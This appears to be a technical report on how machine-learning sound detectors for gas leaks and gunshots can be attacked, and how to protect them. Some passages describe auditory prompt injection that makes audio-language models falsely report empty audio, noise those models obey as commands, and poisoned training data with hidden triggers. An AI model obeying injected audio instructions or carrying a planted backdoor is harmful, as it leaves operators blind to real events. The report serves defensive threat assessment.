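Su and colleagues lead with Editing Precision, a score they devised. It counts the target cells changed as intended, adds the other cells left unchanged, and divides by the total number of cells. This is plain accuracy over the whole activity matrix. If s is the share of cells the attacker wants to change, S the success rate in those cells and U the rate of unintended changes elsewhere, then:

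Editing Precision = s × S + (1 − s) × (1 − U)

The recordings used with the CRNN have six sound classes. A three-second edit to one class in a 25-second clip therefore covers 3/25 × 1/6 of the matrix, or 2%. The household recordings have ten classes, so the same edit in a 10-second clip covers 3/10 × 1/10, or 3%. These shares reproduce the published scores:

CRNN: 0.02 × 0.8181 + 0.98 × 0.9482 = 94.56%

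ATST-SED: 0.03 × 0.9177 + 0.97 × 0.9933 = 99.10%

The second result differs from the published figure by 0.01 percentage points, which rounding can explain. The formula matches the scores of the three older methods on both detectors just as closely.

An attacker who changed nothing would have S = 0 and U = 0 but would still score 98% on the CRNN and 97% on ATST-SED.

| Editing Precision | CRNN | ATST-SED |
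|---|---|---|
| New attack | 94.56% | 99.11% |
| Two older methods that alter the whole clip | 87.84% and 85.59% | 96.51% and 96.53% |
| Older method that alters part of the clip | 97.45% | 98.03% |
| No attack at all | 98% | 97% |

On the CRNN, making no attack at all would score higher than any of the four attacks. The score has the same flaw as accuracy when events are rare, because the cells that matter are far outnumbered by those that don't. A reported score of 99% is therefore very little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

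The attack's precision depends on both its success rate in the target frames and its rate of unintended changes. A 25-second clip with six classes has 150 class-seconds of output, of which the attacker wants to change three. On the CRNN, the attack changed about 2.5 of those three as intended, but it also changed about 7.6 others by accident, because the 5.18% rate of unintended changes applies to the remaining 147 class-seconds. On ATST-SED, it changed about 2.8 as intended and only 0.65 by accident, so the claim of precision holds for the newer detector but is weak for the older one.

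Even the frame success rate does not show how many alarms an attacker could suppress. If 8% of a three-second event survives on ATST-SED, about a quarter of a second is still detected. In the shop, where any glass event of 100 ms raises the alarm, that would be enough if the frames were consecutive. The attack may instead delete most events completely and fail on the rest. Causing a false alarm is easier than suppressing a real one, because an inserted event doesn't need to fill all three seconds.

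Su and colleagues do not report separate results for inserting and deleting events, or results for whole events. False alarms were much easier to cause than missed events in the 2022 study, so a defender should ask for both sets of results before treating 92% as the chance of hiding a break-in.

### What the attack would need outside the laboratory

The researchers changed audio files and fed them straight to the detectors, without playing anything through a loudspeaker. To do the same, an attacker would need a copy of the model and control of the stream between the microphone and the software. Anyone with that control could also replace the audio outright.

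Live use would be harder still, because the attack computes its change from an existing recording, and an attacker would not have a recording of a sound such as a breaking window before it happened. An attacker could delay the audio stream while computing the change, but the delay might be noticeable. The method is better suited to editing stored recordings, for instance before investigators run them through a detector.

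The added noise would often be audible. At 13.55 decibels, the original sound has only about 23 times the energy of the noise. That figure is an average over the whole clip, but the attack adds noise only to the edited part. If a ten-second clip were equally loud throughout, the ratio during the three altered seconds would be about 8.3 decibels, so the noise would have about a seventh of the sound's energy. For the CRNN, the same correction lowers 20.16 decibels to about 11. A person listening to an altered clip might well notice that something was wrong, but nobody listens to the audio when a detector runs unattended.

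Some processing also weakens the attack. Downsampling cut its success on ATST-SED to 51%, though attackers could adapt to a defence they knew about.

### From a digital file to a loudspeaker

A sound computed to fool a model is harder to use when it is played aloud in a room, because it changes before it reaches the model. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) attributes this difficulty to reverberation and to noise from the loudspeaker and microphone, and describes an early success against a speech recogniser. Researchers have since attacked many voice systems this way, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists physical attacks on speech recognition and speaker verification going back to 2015. The test conditions often favour the attacker. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), for example, the loudspeaker stood 30 centimetres from the microphone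 in a soundproof studio.

Evidence on environmental sounds is newer. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) studied an attacker who has no access to the target system but suspects it is related to CLAP. CLAP is a family of public audio encoders that link sounds with text descriptions, and developers reuse them in many products. The attacker develops the attack entirely on the public encoders and hopes it also works on the target.

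The team either added a quiet perturbation to an existing recording or generated a new sound, such as a different gunshot, that the public encoders mistake for something else. They played both kinds of sound through a desktop loudspeaker, on a noisy street in Hollywood and in a parked car, and recorded them with a professional microphone and an iPhone.

The hardest test used Audio Flamingo 2 as the target, because its encoder shares no trained parameters with the public ones. With the iPhone recordings, the generated sounds produced the attacker's chosen label 18% to 19% of the time, compared with 1.25% to 11.8% for the quiet perturbations. After playback, the perturbations still worked against the public encoders for which the team had computed them, so transmission through air does not by itself protect a system whose model is known.

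This is the strongest sign so far that computed attacks on environmental sound can work when played through a loudspeaker, but its practical reach is limited. The microphone was directly in front of the loudspeaker, 46 centimetres away. At 10 metres in the open, the sound would be about 27 decibels quieter. Audio Flamingo 2 was also not a strong detector, as it correctly labelled only 40% to 49% of the unaltered recordings. The experiment tested labels for whole clips, not event times, and did not include any commercial product.

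Some of the generated sounds may also be poor examples of what they are supposed to be. The check on whether a generated gunshot was still a gunshot used two other neural networks and no human listeners. In one of the two datasets, Audio Flamingo 2 recognised 49% of real recordings but only 18% of generated sounds that contained no attack.

An attacker who generates a new sound could trigger an alarm with audio that bystanders consider harmless, or get violent audio past software that screens uploaded files. The attacker cannot hide a real event this way, because a burglar can't choose what noise a breaking window makes.

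Shared components create a more general risk, because an attacker can download the same pretrained encoder that a factory builds on. The factory gains little protection by training the encoder further. When Torp and colleagues trained a public encoder for 20 more rounds, the attack's success rate fell only from 86% to 82%.

### Monitors that use audio-language models

A system that asks an audio-language model what happened in a recording has further weaknesses because the model's output depends on words as well as sounds. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) tested models on recordings in which a voice mentions a sound that never occurs, such as a car horn, before the model answers a question about that sound. Audio Flamingo 3 answered as if the sound had occurred in 53% of one set of tests, compared with 2% when only a written question implied it. With sounds selected to be more misleading,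 the figures were 67% and 16%. Qwen2.5-Omni reached 95% on those sounds.

This attack needs no computation or knowledge of the model. If the result holds for a live microphone, someone could cause a false report by talking near it. An ordinary frame-by-frame detector has no comparable weakness, since it does not interpret what people say. That is a good reason to let such a detector decide when to raise an alarm and to use a language model only to search or summarise.

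Computed attacks can also make these models ignore a recording. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered audio files so that 13 models did what the attacker wanted instead of what the user wanted. One aim was to make the models answer that the audio was empty or that they could not process audio. In a monitoring system, "The audio is empty" would look like a report that nothing had happened.

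The attack's average success rate across the different aims ranged from 79% to 96%. Changing only 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording still produced the false answer 58% of the time on the smallest model, and changing 30 seconds produced it 89% of the time.

The researchers then sent altered files to three commercial services. In 88%, 97% and 57% of cases respectively, the services replied that they could not hear the audio. These rates overstate how well the attack works in general, because the team used only files that had already worked on its own copies of the models. The first two services run versions of those models, while the third shares only its audio encoder with one of them.

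Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model, and they did not test real devices. They call the changes imperceptible, but their noise measure does not count the reverberation they add, because it compares the altered file with a copy of the original that already has that reverberation. A listener who knows how the room normally sounds might notice it.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed noise that Qwen2-Audio interpreted as spoken commands, such as an instruction to delete calendar events. The attack worked every time when the noise was supplied as a digital file, and the researchers also demonstrated it over the air, through a loudspeaker. They had full access to the model and tested voice commands, not sound event detection.

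### Tampering with the training data

An attacker who can alter the training data may not need access to the finished system. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to recognise six kinds of vehicle at road junctions in Melbourne, then relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the collection, as cars. The retrained network labelled 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

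The 0.5% figure understates the scale of the attack. The training data contained only about 182 trucks, and the attacker relabelled 26% of them. The published percentages also imply a test set of about 39 trucks.

The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence of good performance because cars made up 84.4% of the recordings, so a network that labelled everything a car would score almost as well. Trucks made up 2.7%. If the original network had recognised most of them, mislabelling nearly all of them should have cut accuracy by about 2.6 points. Accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the original network was already poor at recognising trucks or that accuracy on other classes happened to improve. Dahme reports that the original network almost never mistook trucks for cars, but not how many trucks it labelled correctly.

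If a class makes up 3% of the test data, missing every example of it lowers accuracy by at most three percentage points. Gunshots and leaks are rarer than that in most collections, so a high overall score can hide total failure on the one sound that matters. Measuring recall for each class on recordings the attacker could not access would reveal that failure.

A hidden trigger is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular sound occurs. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes earlier attacks that used bird calls, rain or whistles as triggers in systems that recognise spoken keywords, and extends the idea to larger speech models. An ordinary acceptance test would reveal such a trigger only if the test included that sound. In Dahme's experiment, adding a trigger had no further effect because the relabelling had already made the network miss nearly all trucks.

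Anomaly detectors have no fault labels to change, but a model may learn that a fault is normal if the machine already has it when the plant records supposedly normal sound. An attacker could exploit this, or could raise the alarm threshold by making unusual noises while the site records the ordinary sound used to set it. These studies tested neither attack, but both require only access to the room at the right time.

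### Ranking the threats at the two example sites

None of these experiments documents a real attack on a working sound detector, so any ranking is a judgement. That judgement should start with how much easier the alternatives are, as the table does for the compressor hall and the city network.

| Route | Compressor hall | City network |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling or covering a sensor | Most likely, especially by staff tired of false evacuations | Possible, but neighbouring sensors may still detect the shot |
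| Imitating the event | Easy for anyone with a compressed-air hose | Easy with fireworks, though a hoax call takes less effort |
| Masking with noise | Difficult, since strong ultrasound may set off the alarm itself | Difficult, since the noise must cover several distant sensors |
| Replacing the digital stream | Needs access to the plant's control network | Needs access to the supplier's or city's network |
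| Tampering with training data | Needs access to the supplier or its data | The same, and it could affect every city the supplier serves |
| Computed perturbation | Least likely, since ordinary loudspeakers cover little of the ultrasonic band | Least likely, since it must work on several sensors at once |

In the hall, the most likely attacker is an insider, who may not mean any harm. A worker who tapes over a microphone to stop the alarms defeats the detector more reliably than any published perturbation would. A cut cable should at least trigger the fault signal that the European standard requires, but a covered microphone may not, unless the detector tests itself with sound.

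Since the detectors cannot tell compressed air from natural gas, one person with a compressed-air hose could deliberately force an evacuation of the hall and perhaps shut off the gas supply too.

In the city, the human reviewer protects against only some attacks. The reviewer will probably notice if the software mistakes a harmless sound for gunfire, but a good recording of gunfire could fool both. If an attack makes the software discard a real shot, the reviewer never hears it.

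A threat model should give computed attacks more weight when simpler routes are well guarded and an attacker has much to gain, or when many sites run the same model. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* points out that a single sound, broadcast by radio or outdoor loudspeakers, could reach many microphones at once, which a person cutting cables cannot do. The attack by Su and colleagues would not work that way, because it needs a new calculation for each recording. A demonstration that one sound could hide real events from a detector several metres away, whatever else was happening in the room, would justify giving this threat a higher priority.

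## Protecting the system against faults and manipulation

A designer can add protections at the microphone, on the link to the control room, inside the model, and in the rule that turns detections into an alarm. Those at the microphone and on the link are mostly cheap and deal with the failures a site is most likely to have.

### Microphones that test themselves

A dead microphone can produce the same signal as a quiet room, so a useful test has to make a sound. The Gassonic Observer-i, an ultrasonic leak detector with a neural network, carries a small sound source for this purpose (MSA, 2016). The source plays a sweep of frequencies, and the detector compares the level at the microphone with a factory reference. If the result is out of tolerance, the detector repeats the test after 30 seconds and again 30 seconds later, then signals an error. The product's manual lists an obstacle in the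 sound's path, a faulty sound source and a faulty microphone as possible causes. The test can therefore reveal tape over the microphone, which a purely electrical check could miss.

The detector tests itself every 15 minutes, according to the specification reproduced by ManualsHive. Including the two repeats, a blocked microphone can go unreported for about 16 minutes, slightly longer than the limit suggested earlier for the two example sites. In that time, the reference leak of 25 grams a second would release 24 kilograms of gas, so the compressor hall still needs its second detector and its conventional gas detectors.

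A test tone also covers only part of the chain. It comes from a source right beside the microphone, so the detector can pass even if new scaffolding blocks the sound from a compressor. The tone also doesn't show whether the neural network still recognises a leak. Releasing compressed air at several points in the hall tests both, though staff can't do that every 15 minutes. Some detectors rely on other checks. Emerson's *GDU-Incus Ultrasonic Gas Leak Detector* (2021) describes a model with four sensing heads and continuous electronic monitoring. A buyer should ask whether this monitoring would detect a covered head.

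Requirements for burglar alarms are looser. CENELEC's *Alarm systems* (2012), the European standard for acoustic glass-break detectors, has four security grades. Only the upper two require the detector to test itself at least once every 24 hours and to give a warning within 180 seconds if someone masks it. A burglar can cover the detector while a shop is open and return at night, so the standard requires the masking check to work while the alarm is off. It also recommends preventing staff from switching the alarm on while a detector is masked.

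### Making faults visible

Plants often connect a detector by a wire whose current represents the reading, normally between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). Currents below 4 mA can then indicate that the detector isn't working. On the Observer-i leak detector, 0 mA means no power, 1 mA a failed acoustic test and 3 mA a disabled unit, while 20 mA is an alarm. A control system that checks only for 20 mA would show the first three conditions as "no leak".

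The alarm relay, a switch that can trigger a siren or shutdown, needs similar care. It signals an alarm when the power fails only in the setting MSA calls failsafe, which is not the factory default. A separate error relay does change state when the power fails, but that helps only if the installer has connected it.

Noise can also make a working detector useless. The sensor in *Ultralow-power standoff acoustic leak detection* (2025) classifies each measurement as quiet, leak or noise, and reports when noise is too loud for reliable detection. Both example sites should have a state like this, so that an operator who sees "too noisy to detect leaks" can send someone with a portable gas detector, instead of seeing "no leak" and doing nothing.

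The customer also has to see these faults. South Side Weekly's *In Chicago, ShotSpotter Failed to Detect Hundreds of Shootings* reports that when the network missed the 55-round shooting in 2022, three nearby sensor locations were out of service and loud surroundings had impaired others. Managers expected repairs to take at least a month. One executive, discussing what to tell a city official, wrote, "I cannot tell him that we have a bunch of down sensors". A contract should give the city a live map of working sensors, so that police know where they depend on callers.

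Failures like these can be common. Mydlarz, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *The Life of a New York City Noise Sensor Network*, followed 31 outdoor sensors for 18 months and found that an average of 73.2% of the expected data arrived, with a range from 23.0% to 94.8%. The causes of the losses included weak Wi-Fi, software bugs and windows that closed on cables. This was a research network, and an alarm network should do better. But if a detector had 95% recall and worked only 73.2% of the time, it would report about 70% of events. A commercial aircraft-noise network around New York promised more than 95% uptime, but it cost $37,000 per sensor per year.

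Mydlarz and colleagues also tried to predict failures from ten measurements of each sensor's health, such as memory use and Wi-Fi strength. Their model had precision and recall of about 69% on a test in which half the examples came from the hour before a failure. That implies that it wrongly flagged about 31% of healthy hours, or about seven hours a day per sensor. An alert when a sensor stops sending data is simpler and more useful.

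### Protecting the link

Authentication lets the receiving software check that audio came from the right sensor and that nobody has changed it. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each block of audio and the block's time and serial number. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects a block with a wrong code or a serial number it has already received. An attacker without the key could not substitute a recording of a quiet night or alter three seconds of the stream.

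Authentication can't stop an attacker from cutting the connection, so the system must treat missing and rejected blocks as faults. It also can't stop someone who plays a sound in the room or controls the sensor itself.

Sensor clocks need a separate check because a sensor can send genuine audio with the wrong timestamp. The GPS corrections and known test sounds described earlier can provide this check.

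SINTRA proposes a trust score for each sensor in its harbour network. A silenced microphone, drifting calibration or a replayed signal would lower the score, and the platform would then isolate the sensor or ignore its data. This would make it harder to plant false alarms through a compromised sensor. But an intruder who silences a microphone wants the system to ignore it, so a low score should also trigger an inspection. SINTRA gives no measurements of how well the scoring works.

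### Making the model harder to fool

The simplest protection inside the model is to train it on recordings with added noise, echoes and different microphones. This prepares it for ordinary variation, but may not protect it against sounds computed to fool it, which are very different from random noise.

Adversarial training adds computed attacks to the training data. For each recording, the software searches for a small change that increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to give the right answer despite the change. *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) tested this on six classifiers of environmental sound with six attack methods and concluded that it is "not a remedy". Attackers needed larger changes to succeed, but the classifiers became considerably less accurate on normal recordings.

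*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) found that well-tuned adversarial training improved two models' results on unaltered recordings, so the method does not always reduce accuracy. The effect depends on the strength of the attacks used in training, so a site should compare recall at its permitted false alarm rate before and after training.

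An ensemble combines the scores of several models, and disagreement between the models can reveal an unfamiliar sound. *Ensemble Confidence Calibration for Sound Event Detection in Open-environment* (2025) uses ensembles to handle such sounds. Su and colleagues suggest that combining models may also explain why their older detector resisted attack better, though their comparison was not like for like. Five models need about five times the computing power of one, and they may share a weakness if they all use the same pretrained encoder.

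### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Randomised smoothing is the one protection of the model that comes with a proof. The software makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than a certain size R can alter that label:

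R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the random noise, and p is a cautious lower estimate of the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. If p is 97.7%, for example, R is twice σ. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared sample values.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied randomized smoothing to five-second environmental recordings, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. Depending on the noise strength, 65.5% to 68.7% of recordings received the correct label with a guarantee.

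The guarantees also covered only tiny changes. At the strongest noise setting, the median guarantee covered changes up to 73 decibels below the recording. For a recording played at 75 decibels, that would be a 2-decibel sound, far quieter than the background in almost any room. The attacks by Su and colleagues added noise only 13.55 and 20.16 decibels below the original sound, with an amplitude roughly 430 to 930 times the guaranteed limit. The two papers used different models and recordings, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain.

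Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, p can't exceed 99.93% at the confidence level Park and colleagues used, so R can't exceed about 3.2σ. Their median results are already at this limit. Using a million copies would take 100 times the computing but raise the limit by only about 36%. Stronger noise widens the guarantee but makes sounds harder to recognise. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) found the same trade-off even with a denoiser in front of the classifier.

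A supplier who advertises "certified robustness" should also state whether the noise was added to the spectrogram or the sound wave. At the strongest setting, Park and colleagues got 68.4% with the spectrogram and 65.5% with the sound wave. The spectrogram result guarantees stability only against changes in the spectrogram, and limits on those changes don't translate directly into limits on changes in the sound. Both results apply to labels for whole clips, so they don't guarantee the detected start or end time of an event. Classifying 10,000 copies of every five-second clip would also require 2,000 classifications a second for each live microphone.

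### Sounds the model has never met

A detector with a fixed list of classes may mislabel an unfamiliar sound as one of them or ignore it. Some systems can reject it as unknown instead. *Towards Open World Sound Event Detection* points out that earlier work on rejection judged whole inputs and did not find when the unknown sound started and stopped. Werning and Haeb-Umbach (2026), in *Audio Diarization*, first find the start and end of every relevant sound, then name it in a second step. Their system performed about as well as a detector with a fixed list and could also detect new sounds.

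Rejecting sounds with low confidence scores is a weak defence against deliberate manipulation. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that adversarial images can receive high confidence scores even when they belong to no known class. A rule that rejects low scores would let them through. If the system rejects an unusual gunshot as unknown, it should send the sound to a reviewer, because discarding it would mean missing a shooting.

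### Filtering the input

Su and colleagues tested whether simple audio processing would undo their attack, which inserts or deletes a chosen event. They tried downsampling, smoothing and adding random noise. Downsampling lowers the sampling rate, for example from 44,100 to 16,000 measurements a second, and then restores it by interpolation. Smoothing replaces each measurement with the mean or median of three neighbouring ones.

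| Filter | Attack success on the CRNN | Attack success on ATST-SED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.81% | 91.77% |
| Downsampling | 72.01% | 50.85% |
| Mean smoothing | 70.57% | 62.85% |
| Median smoothing | 76.48% | 56.76% |
| Added noise | 80.26% | 80.87% |

Downsampling nearly halved the attack's success rate on the newer detector but cut it by only about 10 percentage points on the older one. Added noise hardly helped the older detector and raised the rate of unintended changes elsewhere in the output from 5.18% to 9.26%.

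These results probably overstate the protection, because Su and colleagues describe no attempt to adapt the attack to the filters. An attacker who knew about the downsampling could include it in the calculation and search for a change that survives it. SINTRA's report describes several other defences that had looked strong but failed against better-adapted attacks.

The paper also gives no accuracy figures for normal recordings after filtering, so a filter that damages the detector could look like a good defence. For example, a detector that reported nothing would defeat every attempt to insert a false event, but it would also miss every real event.

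Downsampling to 16,000 measurements a second would leave the Observer-i's neural network with nothing to analyse in the compressor hall, because it removes everything above 8,000 Hz and the network analyses sound from 12,000 Hz upwards.

In Alexandropoulos's thesis, a denoising autoencoder, which tries to remove noise before classification, reduced attack success by 5% to 10% without noticeably affecting accuracy on clean recordings. The thesis also used the denoiser to detect attacks by flagging any recording whose label changed after denoising. Every flag in the test was correct, so the method may be useful as a warning, but it caught only about 34% of the attacks.

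### Two detectors and the noise they share

A second detector can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on the rule that combines the two. Suppose each has recall R and false positive rate f, and their errors are independent:

both must detect: recall = R², false positive rate = f²

either may detect: recall = 1 − (1 − R)², false positive rate = 2f − f²

If two detectors each have 90% recall and miss events independently, requiring both to trigger gives a recall of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, while accepting either gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. The table also assumes a false positive rate of 0.1% and ten-second windows. Its last two columns drop the independence assumption and instead assume that half of each detector's false alarms come from noises that trigger both, and that eight in ten misses happen because a loud machine hides the event from both.

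| Rule | Recall if independent | False alarms a day if independent | Recall with shared noise | False alarms a day with shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 8.6 | 90% | 8.6 |
| Both must detect | 81% | 0.009 | 88% | 4.3 |
| Either may detect | 99% | 17.3 | 92% | 13.0 |

Noise that affects both detectors removes most of the benefit of combining them. Requiring both to report an event now halves the false alarms, whereas it would cut them by 99.9% if the detectors' errors were independent. Accepting a report from either now catches only two more events in 100 than a single detector does, instead of nine more with independent errors. A site can measure how often the detectors make the same errors by logging each one separately for a few weeks and staging events while the machines run.

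Sensors that measure different things share fewer causes of error. A gas detector doesn't respond to a squealing belt, and a vibration sensor on a bearing is largely unaffected by a passing truck. At the Port of Kemi, SINTRA combines outdoor microphones with two cameras, vibration sensors and approach sensors along the same fence. Someone who drowns out the microphones would still have to avoid detection by the other sensors. Different types of sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply or network.

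The time allowed between the two detections also matters. British police normally respond to a remotely monitored burglar alarm only if the system has confirmed the activation or a person at the scene reports an offence, according to NSI, which certifies alarm installers. CIA Alarms' *Intruder Alarm Confirmation* explains that the most common form of confirmation requires two separate detectors to trigger within 30 minutes of each other. If two independent detectors each raised 8.6 false alarms a day, about three pairs a day would fall within 30 minutes of each other by chance. If each raised one a month, this would happen about once in 59 years. A long confirmation period therefore filters out false alarms effectively only if each detector already raises few of them.

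The police have a practical reason for the rule. Devon & Cornwall Police cite a national policy under which a site loses its police response after three false calls in 12 months. A shop that called the police whenever either of two detectors triggered could soon lose that response.

### A person who listens

A human reviewer acts as a second detector. If the software flags 90% of gunshots and the reviewer confirms 95% of those, police are alerted to 85.5% of gunshots. ShotSpotter's reviewers can overrule its software, but they can't confirm a sound that never reaches them. According to an internal email, the network had audio of the 55-round shooting it missed. The example city should therefore also send reviewers sounds that score just below the threshold, along with a random sample of those the software rejected. It can slip in known recordings of gunfire and fireworks to measure the reviewers'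 errors.

SINTRA also proposes attaching the detector's output and the original recording to each automated report so that staff can check it. This gives the reviewer more evidence than a red light or a written summary would.

The hall can't use a human listener in the same way, because its alarm has to sound within 15 seconds and people can't hear ultrasound unless software lowers its pitch.

### Matching the rule to the hazard

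The rule for combining sensors also determines whether it is easier to plant a false alarm or to hide a real event. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of fooling each of two sensors, independently, either into reporting an event that didn't happen or into missing one that did.

| Rule | Chance of planting a false alarm | Chance of hiding a real event |
|---|---|---|
| Both must detect | 9% | 51% |
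| Either may detect | 51% | 9% |

Requiring both makes sense where a false alarm does more harm than a miss, for example when an alarm sends armed police to a street. If a missed event could kill people and the response is fairly harmless, such as evacuating a hall, it makes sense to accept either.

The example hall already requires only one detector for an evacuation but both detectors in a pair for a shutdown. As a result, a strip of tape over one microphone disables that pair's automatic shutdown. Once the self-test reveals the fault, either the remaining detector should be able to trigger the shutdown alone, or the plant should stop the compressor until someone repairs the faulty one. The first option makes false shutdowns more likely, and an insider could force a shutdown by covering one microphone and aiming a compressed-air hose at the other.

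Adding a third detector and requiring any two to agree reduces this problem. With the same error rates and independent errors, recall is 97.2%, and a false shutdown occurs about once in 39 days. If one microphone fails unnoticed, the other two can still shut off the gas, with 81% recall. Three microphones in the same noise would do worse. The detectors themselves must also be better, because even one false shutdown in 39 days far exceeds the hall's limit of one in two years.

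Automatic responses to suspected attacks need the same scrutiny. SINTRA suggests that a system could demand higher confidence before raising an alert when its data looks suspicious. That would reduce false alarms planted by attackers, but an attacker could also create suspicious data to raise the threshold and then break in while it is high. A hall or a shop should not use such a rule for its main alarm.

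SINTRA also suggests switching to a simpler detector when the main one seems compromised, which is safer if the simpler one still covers the hazard. The Observer-i can bypass its neural network and raise an alarm on loudness alone. However, its factory threshold in that mode is 79 decibels, compared with 54 decibels for the neural network, so a leak would have to be 25 decibels louder at the microphone to trigger an alarm. The hall's operators should test the detector's coverage in both modes.

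Most sites should start with self-tests, visible fault reporting and authenticated links, then choose the combination rule. Protections against computed attacks can wait until these are in place, unless the threat model includes a specific reason to expect one.

| Protection | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test tone | Blocked or broken microphone | Built into leak detectors on sale; no published failure rates | Low; faults can last about 16 minutes |
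| Visible fault and noise states | Silence that looks like safety | Chicago's missed shooting and New York's lost data show the need | Low, plus prompt repairs |
| Authenticated link | Replaced or altered audio | Established cryptography; no help against sounds in the room | Low to moderate; someone must manage the keys |
| Clock checks | Wrong times and positions | GPS kept sensors within a fraction of a millisecond in tests | Low |
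| Training on varied noise | Ordinary changes in sound | Good for conditions that the training covers | More recordings |
| Adversarial training | Computed attacks | Mixed: accuracy fell in one study and rose in another | Longer training and new tests |
| Ensemble | Errors that differ between models | Limited for sound event detection | Several times the computing |
| Randomised smoothing | Very small changes to the audio | Proof, but only for changes about 73 decibels or more below the sound | Thousands of runs per clip |
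| Rejection of unfamiliar sounds | Sounds outside the training list | Promising for new sounds, weak against attacks | Staff time to review them |
| Input filters | Computed attacks not adapted to the filter | Attack success fell by 2 to 41 points | Low, but may remove the target sound |
| Two sensors, both required | False and planted alarms | 81% recall if independent; shared noise weakens the benefit | A second sensor and more misses |
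| Two sensors, either accepted | Missed and hidden events | 99% recall if independent; shared noise weakens the benefit | A second sensor and more false alarms |
| Human listener | Harmless sounds that the software flags | Long use in gunshot detection, with few public error rates | Staff at all hours and a delay |

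## Which laws and safety standards apply

No law requires every site to adopt these protections. A site's duties depend mostly on what its alarm sets off and whom its microphones might record. The compressor hall has to follow rules on explosions and machinery. A city network has to follow AI and privacy law in Europe, but mainly its contract with the supplier in the United States. The European rules below are those that would apply if both example sites were in the EU, and the dates are those in force in December 2026.

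### What an integrity level demands

A safety function is an automatic action that keeps a plant safe, such as shutting off the gas when a leak starts. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The level depends on how much the function must reduce the risk. For a function needed no more than once a year, the level sets the maximum probability that it will fail when needed.

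| Level | Permitted failures | Staged leaks needed to show it, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column, which is not part of the standard, uses the same statistics, at 95% confidence, as the requirement for 60 staged leaks in the hall. Engineers normally calculate the failure rate from how often parts such as relays and sensors break down. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead prescribes how to specify, write, review and test it, with stricter methods at higher levels.

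Reliable electronics can still miss a leak. For gas detection, the International Society of Automation's technical report TR84.00.07 therefore multiplies three figures: the share of leaks the detectors cover, the share of time the equipment works, and the share of detected leaks in which the response prevents serious harm. If these are 95%, 99.5% and 90% in the hall, the result is 85%, so the electronics meet SIL 2 but the protection as a whole falls short of SIL 1. A supplier's SIL certificate normally covers the electronics and how the company developed the software, and does not measure recall.

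IEC 61508 and its version for process plants, IEC 61511, are voluntary, but safety inspectors commonly treat them as the benchmark for good practice.

### Why a learned detector usually stays outside the safety function

IEC 61508 calls for developers to trace each safety requirement through the design and code to a test. This is hard to do for a neural network, because nobody can point to the part that recognises, for example, a compressor leak. The network's miss rate also changes with background noise, so a rate measured at the factory may not hold in the compressor hall. Each retraining changes the software, so the developer has to verify it again. The standard's list of software techniques recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That entry doesn't cover detection, but it shows a cautious approach to AI in safety software.

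The main guidance on the problem is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It also sorts AI into three classes: AI that can meet existing safety standards, AI that needs extra measures, and AI for which no adequate measures are known. A neural leak detector would at best fall into the second class and need extra measures, such as a conventional backup.

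TR 5469 contains no mandatory requirements, according to the testing company Nemko. Its planned successor, the TS 22440 series, gives specific details on machine learning and covers how security threats can affect safety, according to BSI, Britain's standards body. The series was still in preparation on 11 April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of part 3.

The usual solution is to use the learned detector as extra protection and not count it toward the required risk reduction. The hall could prove that reduction with its conventional gas detectors and let the ultrasonic pair shut off the gas as well. The network could then start a shutdown but never block one. The plant would still have to check that a needless shutdown is safe. A more cautious plant would use the network only to alert the control room and leave the decision to an operator.

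A plant that wants to rely on ultrasonic detection could switch off the neural network and detect leaks by loudness alone, since engineers can analyse a loudness-based detector like any other electronics. But the neural network, the hardest part to certify, also lets the Observer-i detect quieter leaks.

### Explosion, machinery and AI law in the hall

Directive 1999/92/EC already requires the hall's operator, as an employer, to assess explosion risks and document its precautions. The detectors must comply with the ATEX Directive, 2014/34/EU, which covers equipment for explosive atmospheres.

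The AI Act adds duties in stages and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if, for example, it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent assessment before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include missed detections, false detections, drift and late outputs among such failures.

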